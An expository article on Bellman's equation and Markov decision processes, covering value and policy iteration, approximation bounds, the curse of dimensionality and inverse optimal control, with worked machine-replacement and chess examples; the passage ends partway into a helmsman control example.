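# Bellman's equation, the optimal policy, and what observed behaviour can be assumed to optimise

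## The control problem and what a policy is

Stochastic control is the mathematics of choosing actions repeatedly in a system that chance also affects. For example, a shopkeeper orders stock without knowing next week's demand, and a driver picks a turn without knowing the traffic ahead. Each action has an immediate cost and also changes the position from which the next action starts. Bellman's equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman (1920–1984), is the standard condition for finding the best rule of action in such a system. Engineers use it to design controllers, and computer scientists use it to train machines by trial and error. Economists, control theorists and machine-learning researchers also reason in the other direction. They observe how a person or an animal acts, assume that the behaviour solves a problem of this kind, and work out which costs would make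 it the solution. To judge whether that assumption is justified, we need to know exactly what it means, which requires stating the problem itself.

### States, actions and costs

Time runs in periods, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each period the system is in a *state* s, which contains all the current information about the system needed to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The decision-maker, or agent, chooses an *action* a from those available in that state. The system then moves to a new state s′ with *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a), the probability of s′ given s and a. Each period also has a *cost* c(s, a).

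Bertsekas (2014), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, uses a shop as his example. The state is the stock on the shelf, the action is the size of the order, and demand is random. Next period's stock is the present stock plus the order minus the demand. The cost is the price of the order plus a charge that depends on the stock left at the end of the period. Stock alone can serve as the state only if past demand doesn't help predict future demand. If busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks, the shopkeeper must add last week's sales to the state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any part of the past that matters. A problem of this form with finitely many states and actions is a Markov decision process.

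The agent wants the *expected discounted cost* to be as small as possible:

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here E means the average over all chance outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Economists and machine-learning researchers usually maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, r(s, a) = −c(s, a), so the two problems are equivalent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards and write β for γ, while Bertsekas uses costs and writes α for γ.

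### Why the answer is a rule and not a list

A policy is a rule that turns the current state into a decision. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) contrasted this with the classical method, which searches all possible sequences of decisions for the one with the best return. He objected that the classical method demands far too much information. An agent never needs to know today what it will do in the tenth period. When nothing is left to chance, the two approaches are equivalent, because the agent can work out in advance every state it will pass through. When chance is involved it cannot, and a schedule fixed at the start makes no use of what the agent learns along the way.

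A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. *Finite horizon model*, a set of course notes from IIT Madras, gives the example of a chess player in a match of two games, with sudden death if the score is level afterwards. Timid play draws a game with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses it. Bold play wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. Only a win helps in sudden death, so the player always plays boldly there and only has to choose a style for the first two games.

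Of the four fixed lists, timid play in both games wins the match with probability of about 0.36, and the other three each win with probability 0.425. The player does better if he looks at the score and plays timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise. He wins the first game with probability 0.45. He then draws the second nine times in ten, which wins the match (0.405 in all), and loses it one time in ten, which levels the score (0.045). If he loses the first game, he can level the score by winning the second (0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475). The match therefore goes to sudden death with probability 0.2925, and he wins that 45 per cent of the time. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives his total probability of winning the match as 0.5366. He is the favourite in the match even though he is more likely than not to lose any single game that he tries to win. The whole gain over the fixed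 lists comes from choosing how to play the second game after seeing the result of the first.

There are far more policies than fixed lists of actions. Atanasov, in *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, counts both for a problem with ten states, ten actions, four periods and a known starting state, and finds 10,000 fixed lists and 10³¹ policies. Nobody could try every policy, but Bellman's method finds the best one by evaluating only 310 combinations of period, state and action.

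In a match of fixed length, the right action depends on both the score and the number of games left. If the process has no last period and its costs and probabilities stay the same, the future from a given state looks the same whenever the agent reaches that state, so the agent can follow the same rule in every period.

### Bellman at RAND

Bellman came to dynamic programming through military work. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, by Dreyfus, reprints the account from Bellman's autobiography. In the summer of 1949 Bellman was a number theorist at Stanford, consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. A colleague there, Ed Paxson, suggested that he look at multistage decision processes. Bellman wrote that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide the mathematics from Charles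 Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who loathed the word "research", but Wilson took office only in January 1953. "Programming" then meant planning, in the military sense of a programme of action.

Bellman began thinking about policies because of a problem about two gold mines and one delicate machine. In either mine, the machine may dig out a fixed fraction of the remaining gold or break beyond repair and end the work, with different odds for each mine. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, explains that the mines were a cover story that could pass security clearance. The machine stood for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, and the mines for two targets. Bellman found that he could state the answer far more easily as a decision than as a formula for the expected haul. The machine should dig in the mine where the expected haul from the next attempt,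 divided by the chance of breaking the machine, is larger. To apply this rule, an operator needs to know only how much gold is left in each mine.

Klein names two earlier examples of this reasoning. Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, worked out during the Second World War how much water to release from reservoirs each month to save coal. Kenneth Arrow, Ted Harris and Jacob Marschak did something similar for stocks of spare parts in a study for the US Navy. Bellman's contribution was to see a general method in such cases. By his own account, he was slow to see that the method also covered control engineering, where a rule that responds to the current state was already called feedback control.

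### What discounting does

The discount factor has a mathematical role and a behavioural one. Mathematically, it keeps the total cost finite. If each period's cost is at most M, the discounted total is at most M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ), a bound that Bertsekas uses throughout. With costs of at most 10 a period and γ = 0.95, the total is at most 200. Without discounting, a policy that costs 1 in every period and one that costs 2 would both have infinite totals, so comparing the totals would not show which policy was better.

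Behaviourally, the discount factor γ makes the agent prefer later costs to earlier ones and earlier rewards to later ones. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 100 counts as 90 if it falls one period from now and as about 35 if it falls ten periods from now. The ratio between one period's weight and the next is always γ, however distant the periods are, so the agent does not change its preference between two future plans merely because their dates have come closer.

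The simplest reason to discount is interest. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, 95.2 put in the bank today will pay a bill of 100 next year, so γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The IIT Madras notes give an example in which an owner receives random offers for an asset and can invest the money once he sells. The best rule is to accept an offer if it is at least as large as the expected value of carrying on, divided by one plus the interest rate. The discount factor in this rule follows from the interest rate and is not a separate assumption.

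Another reason to discount is that the process may end. Suppose that it continues after each period with probability γ, whatever the agent does. A cost due in period t then arises only with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum above. With γ = 0.95, the process lasts 20 periods on average. The gold mines have the same structure, except that the chance of continuing depends on the mine, so the operator's choice of mine also determines the discount.

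The last reason is impatience, a preference for having good things sooner and bad things later. An engineer can look up an interest rate and may be able to estimate a failure rate, but an observer has to assume a value for a stranger's impatience or infer one from behaviour. Even if a discount factor of 0.95 is correct, the observer cannot tell from it whether the person is impatient, has money earning interest or doubts that the process will last.

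### The cost-to-go

Fix a policy π and a starting state s. The *cost-to-go* of the policy is the expected discounted cost from there onward:

J_π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ], with s₀ = s and every action chosen by π

It is a function that assigns one number to each state. When the problem uses rewards instead of costs, this function is called the *value function*, V. In the chess match, the reward is 1 for winning the match and there is no discounting, so the value of a state is the player's chance of winning the match from there. Under the policy that depends on the score, that chance is 0.537 at the start, 0.945 after winning the first game and 0.2025 after losing it. The value at the start is the average of the two later values, weighted by the chances of reaching them, 0.45 and 0.55.

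The lowest attainable cost-to-go from state s is J*(s), the minimum of J_π(s) over all policies π. A policy is *optimal* if it attains this minimum in every state. The definition of J* takes the minimum separately for each state, so the existence of an optimal policy needs proof. If there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists, and the proof uses Bellman's equation.

### The problem run backwards

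In the *forward problem*, the costs, the transition probabilities and γ are known, and the task is to find the optimal policy. In the *inverse problem*, an observer has a record of states and actions, which gives some knowledge of the policy, and wants to infer the costs, the beliefs or the discount factor behind it. Rawat and Rust survey the two fields that study the inverse problem, dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning. In the standard case, both fields assume that the people they observe are rational, meaning that their choices maximise an expected reward given their beliefs.

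An observer who only wants to describe or copy the behaviour can fit a rule to the record without this assumption. The costs become useful when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so its past provides little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

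Such an inference can rest on a stronger or a weaker claim about the owners. The strongest claim is that an agent *computes the optimum*, meaning that a calculation in its head or on a machine finds the policy. A weaker claim is that the agent *behaves as if it did*, meaning that its policy is optimal for the stated costs, probabilities and discount factor, however it arrived at that policy. It is also possible that the agent does neither, and that a rule of thumb, a mistaken belief or a short planning horizon describes it better.

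The chess player illustrates all of these. He may follow the optimal policy because he has worked through the probabilities, or he may know nothing of them and follow it because a lead makes him nervous and he plays for a draw when ahead. If he attacks in every game, he wins the match with probability 0.425 instead of the 0.537 he could have had, so he is not optimising unless he cares about something besides the match, such as avoiding dull games.

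The claim that people compute optimal policies looks weak as a general description. Rust (2019), in *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?*, argues that dynamic programming has had enormous influence on economics and engineering, but that individuals and firms have seldom used it to make better decisions. He argues that real problems are often too fuzzy to write down, and he calls the assumption of unbounded rationality "empirically untenable". The as-if claim could still hold, since practice or imitation might bring people to a good policy without any calculation, but it is also disputed. Meyer and Hutchinson (2016), in *(When) Are We Dynamically Optimal?*, observe that marketing modellers commonly assume that firms and consumers choose optimally over time, while behavioural researchers point to experiments in which people frequently do not.

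This distinction matters for the Danish forecast. Car owners would look optimal in the historical data if their habits merely suited the old tax, but the forecast assumes they would also choose optimally under a tax they have never faced.

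## From the Bellman equation to the optimal policy

A firm owns a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine costs nothing to run and wears out with probability 0.2 each period. When the machine is worn, the firm can keep it, which costs 2 a period in repairs and leaves it worn, or pay 6 to have a good machine next period. The firm's discount factor is γ = 0.9. Keeping the worn machine is cheaper by 4 today, so the firm has to decide whether having a good machine next period is worth that much.

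With only one decision to make, the owner could work out what each rule costs and pick the cheaper one. Larger problems have far too many policies for that, but Bellman's equation can be used to find the best policy by comparing actions in one state at a time.

### The principle of optimality

Bellman derived his equation from what he called the principle of optimality. Under an optimal policy, whatever the first state and the first decision are, the "remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. Suppose instead that the owner's policy is optimal today, but that its instructions for a good machine next period are not the best available. If he replaced only those instructions with better ones, today's cost and the chance of having a good machine next period would stay the same, but the later costs would fall, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

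The argument assumes that later costs add to today's, and that the agent will give them the same relative weights next period as now. It fails for an agent whose preference between costs on two future dates changes as those dates approach.

Since the cost from today onward is today's cost plus γ times the cost from tomorrow onward, the cost-to-go of a fixed policy π that picks one action in each state satisfies

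J_π(s) = c(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) J_π(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the agent acts optimally from tomorrow on, only today's action remains to be chosen, and this gives the Bellman equation:

J\*(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) J\*(s′) ]

For the machine, it is a pair of equations:

J\*(good) = 0.9 × [ 0.8 J\*(good) + 0.2 J\*(worn) ]

J\*(worn) = the smaller of 2 + 0.9 J\*(worn) and 6 + 0.9 J\*(good)

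The first equation makes J\*(good) equal to 0.643 times J\*(worn). Suppose replacing a worn machine is cheaper than keeping it. Then J\*(worn) = 6 + 0.9 × 0.643 J\*(worn), so J\*(worn) = 14.24 and J\*(good) = 9.15. Keeping the machine for one more period and acting optimally afterwards would cost 2 + 0.9 × 14.24 = 14.81, which is more than 14.24, as supposed. Suppose instead that keeping is cheaper. Then J\*(worn) = 20 and J\*(good) = 12.86, but replacing would cost 6 + 0.9 × 12.86 = 17.57, which is less than 20 and contradicts the supposition. So the owner should replace a worn machine, even though keeping it is cheaper today.

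Guessing and checking works for two states, but it does not show whether the equation always has a solution, whether it can have more than one, or whether a solution is the lowest attainable cost. In a problem with a last period, the agent can start at the end and work backwards. Here there is no last period and J\* appears on both sides of the equation, so these points need proof.

### The Bellman operator

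The proof treats the right-hand side of the equation as an operation on any list of numbers J, with one number for each state:

(TJ)(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

T is the *Bellman operator*. (TJ)(s) is the lowest expected cost of a one-period problem with a final cost of J(s′), discounted by γ. Applying T twice gives the lowest expected cost over two periods with the same final cost function, and so on. A list solves the Bellman equation if T leaves it unchanged, that is, if it is a *fixed point* of T.

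*Discounted cost MDPs*, a chapter of course notes from IIT Madras, builds the theory on two simple properties of T:

- T is *monotone*. If J(s) ≤ J′(s) in every state, then (TJ)(s) ≤ (TJ′)(s) in every state. Raising the final bills cannot make any action cheaper, so it cannot lower the minimum.
- Adding a constant d to every entry of J adds exactly γd to every entry of TJ. The probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so every action becomes dearer by γd.

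Together they show that T brings any two lists closer. Measure the distance between J and J′ by the largest difference in any state, and write it ‖J − J′‖. This measure is the *sup norm*, or max norm. If the distance is d, then J − d ≤ J′ ≤ J + d in every state. Applying T to all three preserves the order and shrinks the constant, as *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15*, a set of slides from UC Santa Barbara, sets out:

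TJ − γd ≤ TJ′ ≤ TJ + γd, and therefore ‖TJ − TJ′‖ ≤ γ ‖J − J′‖

A *contraction* is an operation that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. Whether T is a contraction depends on the norm. T does not always shrink Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences, although Rawat and Rust describe the norm as Euclidean. In the machine example, if the entry for a good machine in the correct list (9.15, 14.24) is lowered by 1, applying T once leaves that entry 0.72 too low and the entry for a worn machine 0.9 too low. The largest error falls from 1 to 0.9, as it must, but the Euclidean distance grows from 1 to 1.15.

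### Exactly one solution

Applying T repeatedly to any list J₀ gives J₁ = TJ₀, J₂ = TJ₁ and so on. Each step changes the list by at most γ times as much as the step before. The changes therefore shrink at least as fast as the terms of a geometric series, so their sum is finite and the lists converge to a limit. Applying T to this limit leaves it unchanged, so it is a fixed point.

The fixed point is unique. If J and J′ were both fixed points, then TJ = J and TJ′ = J′, so the contraction property would give ‖J − J′‖ ≤ γ ‖J − J′‖. Since γ is below 1, the distance must be zero, so J = J′. This argument is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to costs.

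Call the fixed point F. It remains to show that F is J\*, the lowest cost that any policy can attain.

### Why the minimising action is optimal

F(s) is the smallest of the totals for the different actions, so F(s) ≤ c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) F(s′) for every action a. Let the agent follow any policy whatever, including one that tosses coins or depends on the entire past. The inequality holds for whichever action it takes in the first period. It also holds in the second period, when it applies to F(s₁), and so on. After N periods the chain of inequalities reads

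F(s₀) ≤ expected discounted cost of the first N periods + γᴺ E[ F(s_N) ]

The entries of F are finite, so the last term goes to zero as N grows, leaving the full expected discounted cost of the policy. For any policy, this cost is therefore at least F in every state.

If the agent chooses, in every state, the action that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation for F, each inequality in the chain becomes an equality, so the cost of this policy is exactly F. Therefore F = J\*, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state. This also proves that an optimal policy exists.

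The optimal policy found this way is deterministic and never changes. Remembering the past would not help the agent, because the state contains everything relevant, and choosing at random is harmless only between actions with equal totals. This is a problem for anyone studying real behaviour, because people in what looks like the same situation do not always act alike. Rawat and Rust explain that economists deal with this by assuming the person sees part of the state that the observer does not, so a deterministic rule looks random to the observer.

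Conversely, *Discounted cost MDPs* proves that an unchanging policy is optimal only if it picks a minimising action in every state. For the inverse problem, optimality therefore becomes a list of inequalities. In each state, the total for the action the agent took must be no larger than the total for each action it rejected.

The proof relied on bounded costs when it dropped the last term. Costs are always bounded when there are finitely many states and actions, but when there are infinitely many, a wrong cost-to-go can also satisfy the Bellman equation. *Total Expected (Discounted) Cost Problem*, a chapter of notes from Brown University, gives an example in which the state is a whole number x and every cost is zero. In each period the state either doubles or returns to 1, with odds that depend on x, and γ = 0.75. The true cost-to-go is zero everywhere. But J(x) = x, which assigns positive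 costs to states that never incur any, also satisfies the Bellman equation because x can grow fast enough to offset the discounting.

### Value iteration

The existence proof also gives a method for computing the solution, called *value iteration*. It starts from any list, usually zeros, and applies T repeatedly until the numbers barely change. If it starts from zeros, the list after k rounds gives the lowest expected cost for a problem that ends after k periods. For the machine, the rounds are as follows.

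| Periods left | Good machine | Worn: keep | Worn: replace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | keep |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3.80 | 6.00 | keep |
| 3 | 0.94 | 5.42 | 6.32 | keep |
| 4 | 1.65 | 6.88 | 6.85 | replace |
| 5 | 2.42 | 8.16 | 7.49 | replace |
| 6 | 3.09 | 8.74 | 8.18 | replace |
| no limit | 9.15 | 14.81 | 14.24 | replace |

With three periods or fewer to go, a new machine cannot save enough on repairs to justify its price. With four, replacing is better by 0.03, and it remains better for every longer horizon.

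The contraction property also gives the speed of convergence. After k rounds the largest error is at most γᵏ times the initial error, here 0.9ᵏ × 14.24, so 69 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. The method slows as γ approaches 1. Cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes up to 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and up to 688 at γ = 0.99.

Value iteration can reveal the form of an optimal policy before anyone has computed it. *Discounted cost MDPs* considers a machine with n grades of wear instead of two. Its running cost rises with wear, it never improves by itself, and a more worn machine is more likely to reach any given worse grade. If value iteration starts from a list of zeros, the values do not fall as wear increases. Each application of T preserves that property, so J\* has it too. The total for keeping the machine therefore rises with wear or stays level, while the total for replacing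 it is the same at every grade. The optimal policy is therefore a threshold policy, which keeps the machine below some grade of wear and replaces it from that grade on. An observer can check this without knowing the costs. If an owner regularly replaces lightly worn machines and keeps heavily worn ones, then, barring exact ties, he is not minimising expected discounted cost in a problem of this kind.

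### Policy iteration

Bellman pointed out in 1954 that the cost function is of less interest than the policy, and suggested improving the policy directly, which he called approximation in policy space. The standard version is *policy iteration*, which Rawat and Rust credit to the American engineer Ronald Howard's work of 1960. It alternates between two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy π by solving the linear equations for J_π, one for each state.
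2. Improve it by choosing, in every state, the action that minimises c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) J_π(s′).

The agent stops when the second step changes nothing.

The new policy π′ is never worse than the old one. By construction, following π′ for one period and π afterwards is at least as good as following π throughout. By monotonicity, the same holds for following π′ for two periods before switching to π, for three periods, and so on indefinitely. If no state improves, J_π satisfies the Bellman equation and π is optimal. Until then, each round produces a strictly better policy. A finite problem has finitely many policies, so the method must stop at an optimal one.

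Suppose the machine's owner starts with the policy of always keeping it. Evaluating this policy gives a cost of 20 for a worn machine and 12.86 for a good one. Replacing a worn machine would cost 17.57, which is less than 20, so he switches to replacing it. Evaluating the new policy gives 14.24 for a worn machine and 9.15 for a good one. Keeping a worn machine would now cost 14.81, which is more than 14.24, so he doesn't switch back and is finished after two evaluations. One improvement is also enough in a two-state example in the IIT Madras notes, again with γ = 0.9, where it cuts the costs from about 24 and 26 to the optimal 7.3 and 7.7.

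Each round of policy iteration takes more computation than a round of value iteration. Rawat and Rust estimate that a round of value iteration takes on the order of |A||S|² operations and the evaluation step of policy iteration takes on the order of |S|³, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Policy iteration tends to be faster on smaller problems with γ near 1, since it needs only a few rounds.

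### What the cost-to-go does

Once the owner has the numbers 9.15 and 14.24, he can compare his actions by adding each one's cost today to 0.9 times the number for the state it leads to next period. He takes the action with the smaller total. Farahmand, in *Structural Properties of Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a choice myopic, because it is made by looking only one step ahead. It is still optimal, because J\* summarises all later costs in one number for each state.

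The totals being compared are *action values*, written Q:

Q\*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) J\*(s′)

Q\*(s, a) is the cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. For a worn machine, it is 14.81 for keeping and 14.24 for replacing. An agent that knows these two figures can pick the action with the lower one without knowing how likely a machine is to wear out.

This matters for the claim that people behave *as if* they had solved the problem. An agent can make far-sighted choices without reasoning far ahead, provided that training, custom or evolution has given it suitable values for the states it meets. Evidence that someone thinks only one step ahead does not by itself show that his policy is bad, because the values he attaches to the next step might be right.

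The owner's two numbers don't even have to be right in absolute terms, because only the difference between them affects his choice. If he adds 100 to both, each action's total rises by 90 and his choice stays the same. Replacing costs 4 more today, so it pays if 0.9 times the difference between worn and good is more than 4, which means a difference of more than 4.44. The true difference is 5.08.

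Differences can also be much easier to find than levels. After six rounds of value iteration, both entries for the machine are still about 6.06 too low, but the difference between them is 5.09, which is almost exactly right. Once the owner has switched to replacing, each round cuts the error in the difference by 82 per cent, but the error in the levels by only about 10 per cent. Rawat and Rust note a related trap in computation, which is that levels can look nearly right when they are not. If a constant C is added to the true values, applying the Bellman operator changes them by only (1 − γ)C. At γ = 0.99, values that are all off by the same 100 therefore fail the Bellman equation by just 1. This error does not affect the choice of action, because it leaves the differences unchanged.

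### Acting on slightly wrong values

Real agents have approximate values at best. Let Ĵ be a list of values that is wrong by at most ε in every state, and let the agent take whichever action looks cheapest according to Ĵ. Its estimate of each action's total is then wrong by at most γε. In the worst case it overestimates the best action by γε and underestimates another by γε, so the action it picks can be truly dearer than the best one by 2γε. It may repeat such a mistake in every period. Discounting and adding the losses gives

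J_π̂(s) − J\*(s) ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

where π̂ is the policy based on Ĵ. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), derived the bound by tightening an earlier result of Bertsekas. They wanted to know whether small errors in learned values could lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour, and the answer is no, as long as γ is not too close to 1. At γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 18ε, and at γ = 0.99 at most 198ε.

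*Upper bounds on policy loss*, a page of lecture notes, suggests that the bound is probably loose. For the machine, it can be exact. The owner's decision changes only if his estimate of the difference between worn and good drops from 5.08 to 4.44, which happens if he underestimates the cost of a worn machine by 0.32 and overestimates the cost of a good one by the same amount. The two actions then look equally good to him, and if he chooses to keep the machine, he pays 20 from the worn state instead of 14.24. He loses 5.76, which is 18 times 0.32, exactly what the bound allows. The bound can also be far too high. After six rounds of value iteration, the values are wrong by 6.06, for which the bound allows a loss of 109. The actual loss is zero, because nearly all of the error is common to both states.

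An agent that doesn't know J\* cannot measure ε directly, but it can bound ε by applying T once to its own values. If no entry changes by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This follows from the contraction property, since all later rounds together can move the values by at most γδ + γ²δ + ….

A policy can fail badly even when its loss in discounted cost is small. Singh and Yee give the case of an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal. If γ = 0.5 and the goal is worth 1, it is worth about 0.001 from ten periods away. Errors of that size in the values may keep the agent from ever setting out, though its discounted loss is tiny. An observer who saw it standing still might conclude that it did not want to reach the goal.

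### Inferring the owner's costs

Suppose an observer sees the owner replace every worn machine. The observer knows that a worn machine costs 2 a period to keep and that a good one wears out with probability 0.2, but doesn't know the owner's full cost of a replacement, including lost production and trouble. If the owner is acting optimally, the observer can infer an upper limit on that cost.

At the ceiling the owner is indifferent between the two actions, so his cost-to-go with a worn machine is the cost of keeping it forever, 2/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 20, and the corresponding figure for a good machine is 12.86. The replacement cost R at which he is indifferent satisfies R + 0.9 × 12.86 = 20, so R = 8.43. The same calculation for any discount factor gives

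R ≤ 2(1 + 0.2γ) / (1 − 0.8γ)

If γ = 0.7, the ceiling is 5.18. If γ = 0, the owner ignores the future and the ceiling is 2, because he then replaces only if replacing costs no more today than keeping. An observer would therefore infer from the same habit a cost of at most 8.43, 5.18 or 2, depending on how patient they assume the owner to be.

An observer who knows the price instead can infer a minimum discount factor, which is 0.77 for an owner who always replaces at a cost of 6. If the observer knows neither, the behaviour only rules out certain combinations of the two. The ceiling also depends on the owner's beliefs. An owner who thinks that good machines wear out half the time expects less from a new one, and at γ = 0.9 his ceiling drops from 8.43 to 5.27, close to that of a much less patient owner with correct beliefs.

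The assumption about the planning horizon can also mislead an observer. An owner with γ = 0.9 who faces a replacement price of 6 and never plans more than three periods ahead always keeps his worn machine. An observer who assumes he plans optimally over an infinite horizon would conclude that replacing it costs him at least 8.43.

None of these choices tests the assumption of optimality. When the replacement cost is unknown, always keeping and always replacing are each optimal for some value of it, an example of how different rewards can produce the same policy. The assumption becomes testable once outside information fixes the cost. For any γ below 1, always replacing is optimal only if the replacement costs less than 12. So if it is known to cost 15 in total, an owner who always replaces cannot be optimal, however patient he is, unless the observer is wrong about his other costs or his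 beliefs.

### The curse of dimensionality

The machine has two states because a single yes-or-no fact describes it. If six gauges described it instead, each with ten possible readings, it would have a million states. If any state could follow any other, a round of value iteration would take on the order of 10¹² operations for each action, and an evaluation in policy iteration would take on the order of 10¹⁸. Each additional gauge would multiply the number of states by ten. Bellman's idea of a policy had removed one source of growth but not this one, which he called the *curse of dimensionality*.

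Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), noted that algorithms can solve a finite problem in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But the number of states, and so the size of the problem, grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the system. They also showed that the problem becomes much harder if the agent sees only part of the state. It is then PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time method exists for it.

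A cleverer method might be expected to avoid the curse when the state consists of continuous quantities, such as temperature or wealth, and costs vary smoothly with them. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that no method can do so in general. They considered a state made up of n continuous quantities and an action made up of m. An algorithm may ask for the cost and the transition probability density at any points it likes, and may use earlier answers to decide where to look next. To find J\* to within ε in the worst case, it needs a number of questions of at least the order of

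( 1 / ((1 − γ)² ε) )²ⁿ⁺ᵐ

The exponent is 2n + m because the transition density depends on the present state, the next state and the action, which together have 2n + m coordinates. To prove the bound, Chow and Tsitsiklis divide this space into small cells. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many of the cells unexamined. A slight change to the density in those cells can make lower-cost states a little more likely without changing the result of any query. The algorithm must then return the same output for both problems, although their true costs-to-go differ by more than 2ε, so its error exceeds ε on at least one of them.

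With three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 7. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 128, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10¹⁴. The bound grows more slowly as γ approaches 1 if the system's starting state soon stops affecting its later states, because (1 − γ) is then not squared, but the exponent stays the same. Known methods come close to these bounds, so the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

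The theorem is about computing J\*, but an agent only needs a good policy, and a policy can be exactly right while the values behind it are far off, as with the machine after six rounds. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally remarked that the bound carries over directly to finding a near-optimal policy. In an erratum (2007), they withdrew their short argument for this claim but still thought it very probably true.

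It is also a result about the worst case, and many problems have structure that an algorithm can exploit. In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust (1997) proved that random sampling algorithms avoid the curse for a class of problems in which the agent chooses among finitely many actions, although Rawat and Rust report that researchers still debate how widely the result applies. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, according to the lecture notes *MDP Basics*. Programs such as AlphaGo cannot compute exact values for all of them, but they play better than any human by approximating the values with a neural network and searching ahead from the current position.

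A person deciding when to change jobs or replace a car faces a state with far more than six components, sees only some of them, and has much less computing power than a Go program. In general, he cannot have calculated the exact optimum. If his behaviour is still close to optimal, either his problem has a structure that makes it easy to solve, or he found a good policy without calculating it.

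## A linear feedback rule and the costs that would make it optimal

Always replacing a worn machine is optimal for some replacement costs, and so is never replacing it. With only two rules, it's hard to tell whether assuming optimality excludes anything. The assumption is more likely to exclude some rules in a problem with a continuous range of them.

Suppose a helmsman is keeping a boat on course. Let the state x be the boat's deviation from its course in degrees, and the action u the correction he makes with the rudder. He follows a linear rule, u = −kx, so he always steers against the deviation and in proportion to it. An observer has measured k, called the *gain*, and wants to know whether there is a cost for which this rule is the optimal policy.

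### Kalman's question

The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked this about linear rules in general in a 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba had also tried to work back from an optimal policy to the criterion it optimises, and solved some simple cases.

In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) describe how designers often chose a cost by trying some weights, computing the optimal controller, and changing the weights until they liked how it behaved. The designers' real criterion was their own judgement, so engineers had a practical reason to start from the control law and ask which costs would make it optimal.

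Kalman assumed that time is continuous, the system is linear, the controller sees every state variable and there is only one control variable. The cost is *quadratic*, meaning that it adds up weighted squares and products of the state variables and the square of the control, with no discounting. Under further technical conditions, he proved that a stable control law is optimal for a cost of this kind exactly when its *return difference* has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency.

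If we cut the feedback loop where the control enters the system and feed in a steady oscillation there, the oscillation moves the state, the control law responds to the state, and its response arrives at the other side of the cut. The return difference is the signal fed in minus the signal that comes back, as a proportion of the signal fed in. Perkins and Cruz (1963), in *The Parameter Variation Problem in State Feedback Control Systems*, relate it to the system's sensitivity to variations in its components. With a return difference of 2, feedback halves the effect of a small variation on the control signal, and with a return difference of 0.5, feedback doubles the effect. So by Kalman's condition, optimal feedback does not increase this effect at any frequency, a property engineers already regarded as good design.

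The condition is easy to check with one state variable. Let x decay at rate d when left alone, so that its rate of change is −dx + u, and let the rule be u = −Kx. For a cost of Qx² + u², Obermayer and Muckler find that the rule is optimal if

Q = K(K + 2d)

The squared size of the return difference at frequency ω is

(ω² + (d + K)²) / (ω² + d²) = 1 + Q / (ω² + d²)

It is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when Q is not negative.

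If d = −1, the system moves away from zero without control. Any K above 1 stabilises it, but Q is positive only if K is above 2. A law with K = 1.5 therefore stabilises the system even though no positive Q makes it optimal. Since an optimal K is more than twice the minimum needed for stability, the system would stay stable at half that gain. Lohmann (2025), in *A Note on Time-Varying Gain in LQR-Design and Kalman-Filtering*, gives the same margin, with gain factors from one half upward, for linear-quadratic optimal laws in general.

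### The helmsman's problem

The helmsman acts once per period and discounts later costs, so Kalman's frequency condition does not apply to him directly. But the Bellman equation can be solved by hand. Suppose the deviation grows by 20 per cent a period if he does nothing, and that gusts add a random disturbance w with mean zero and variance σ², independent from one period to the next:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w

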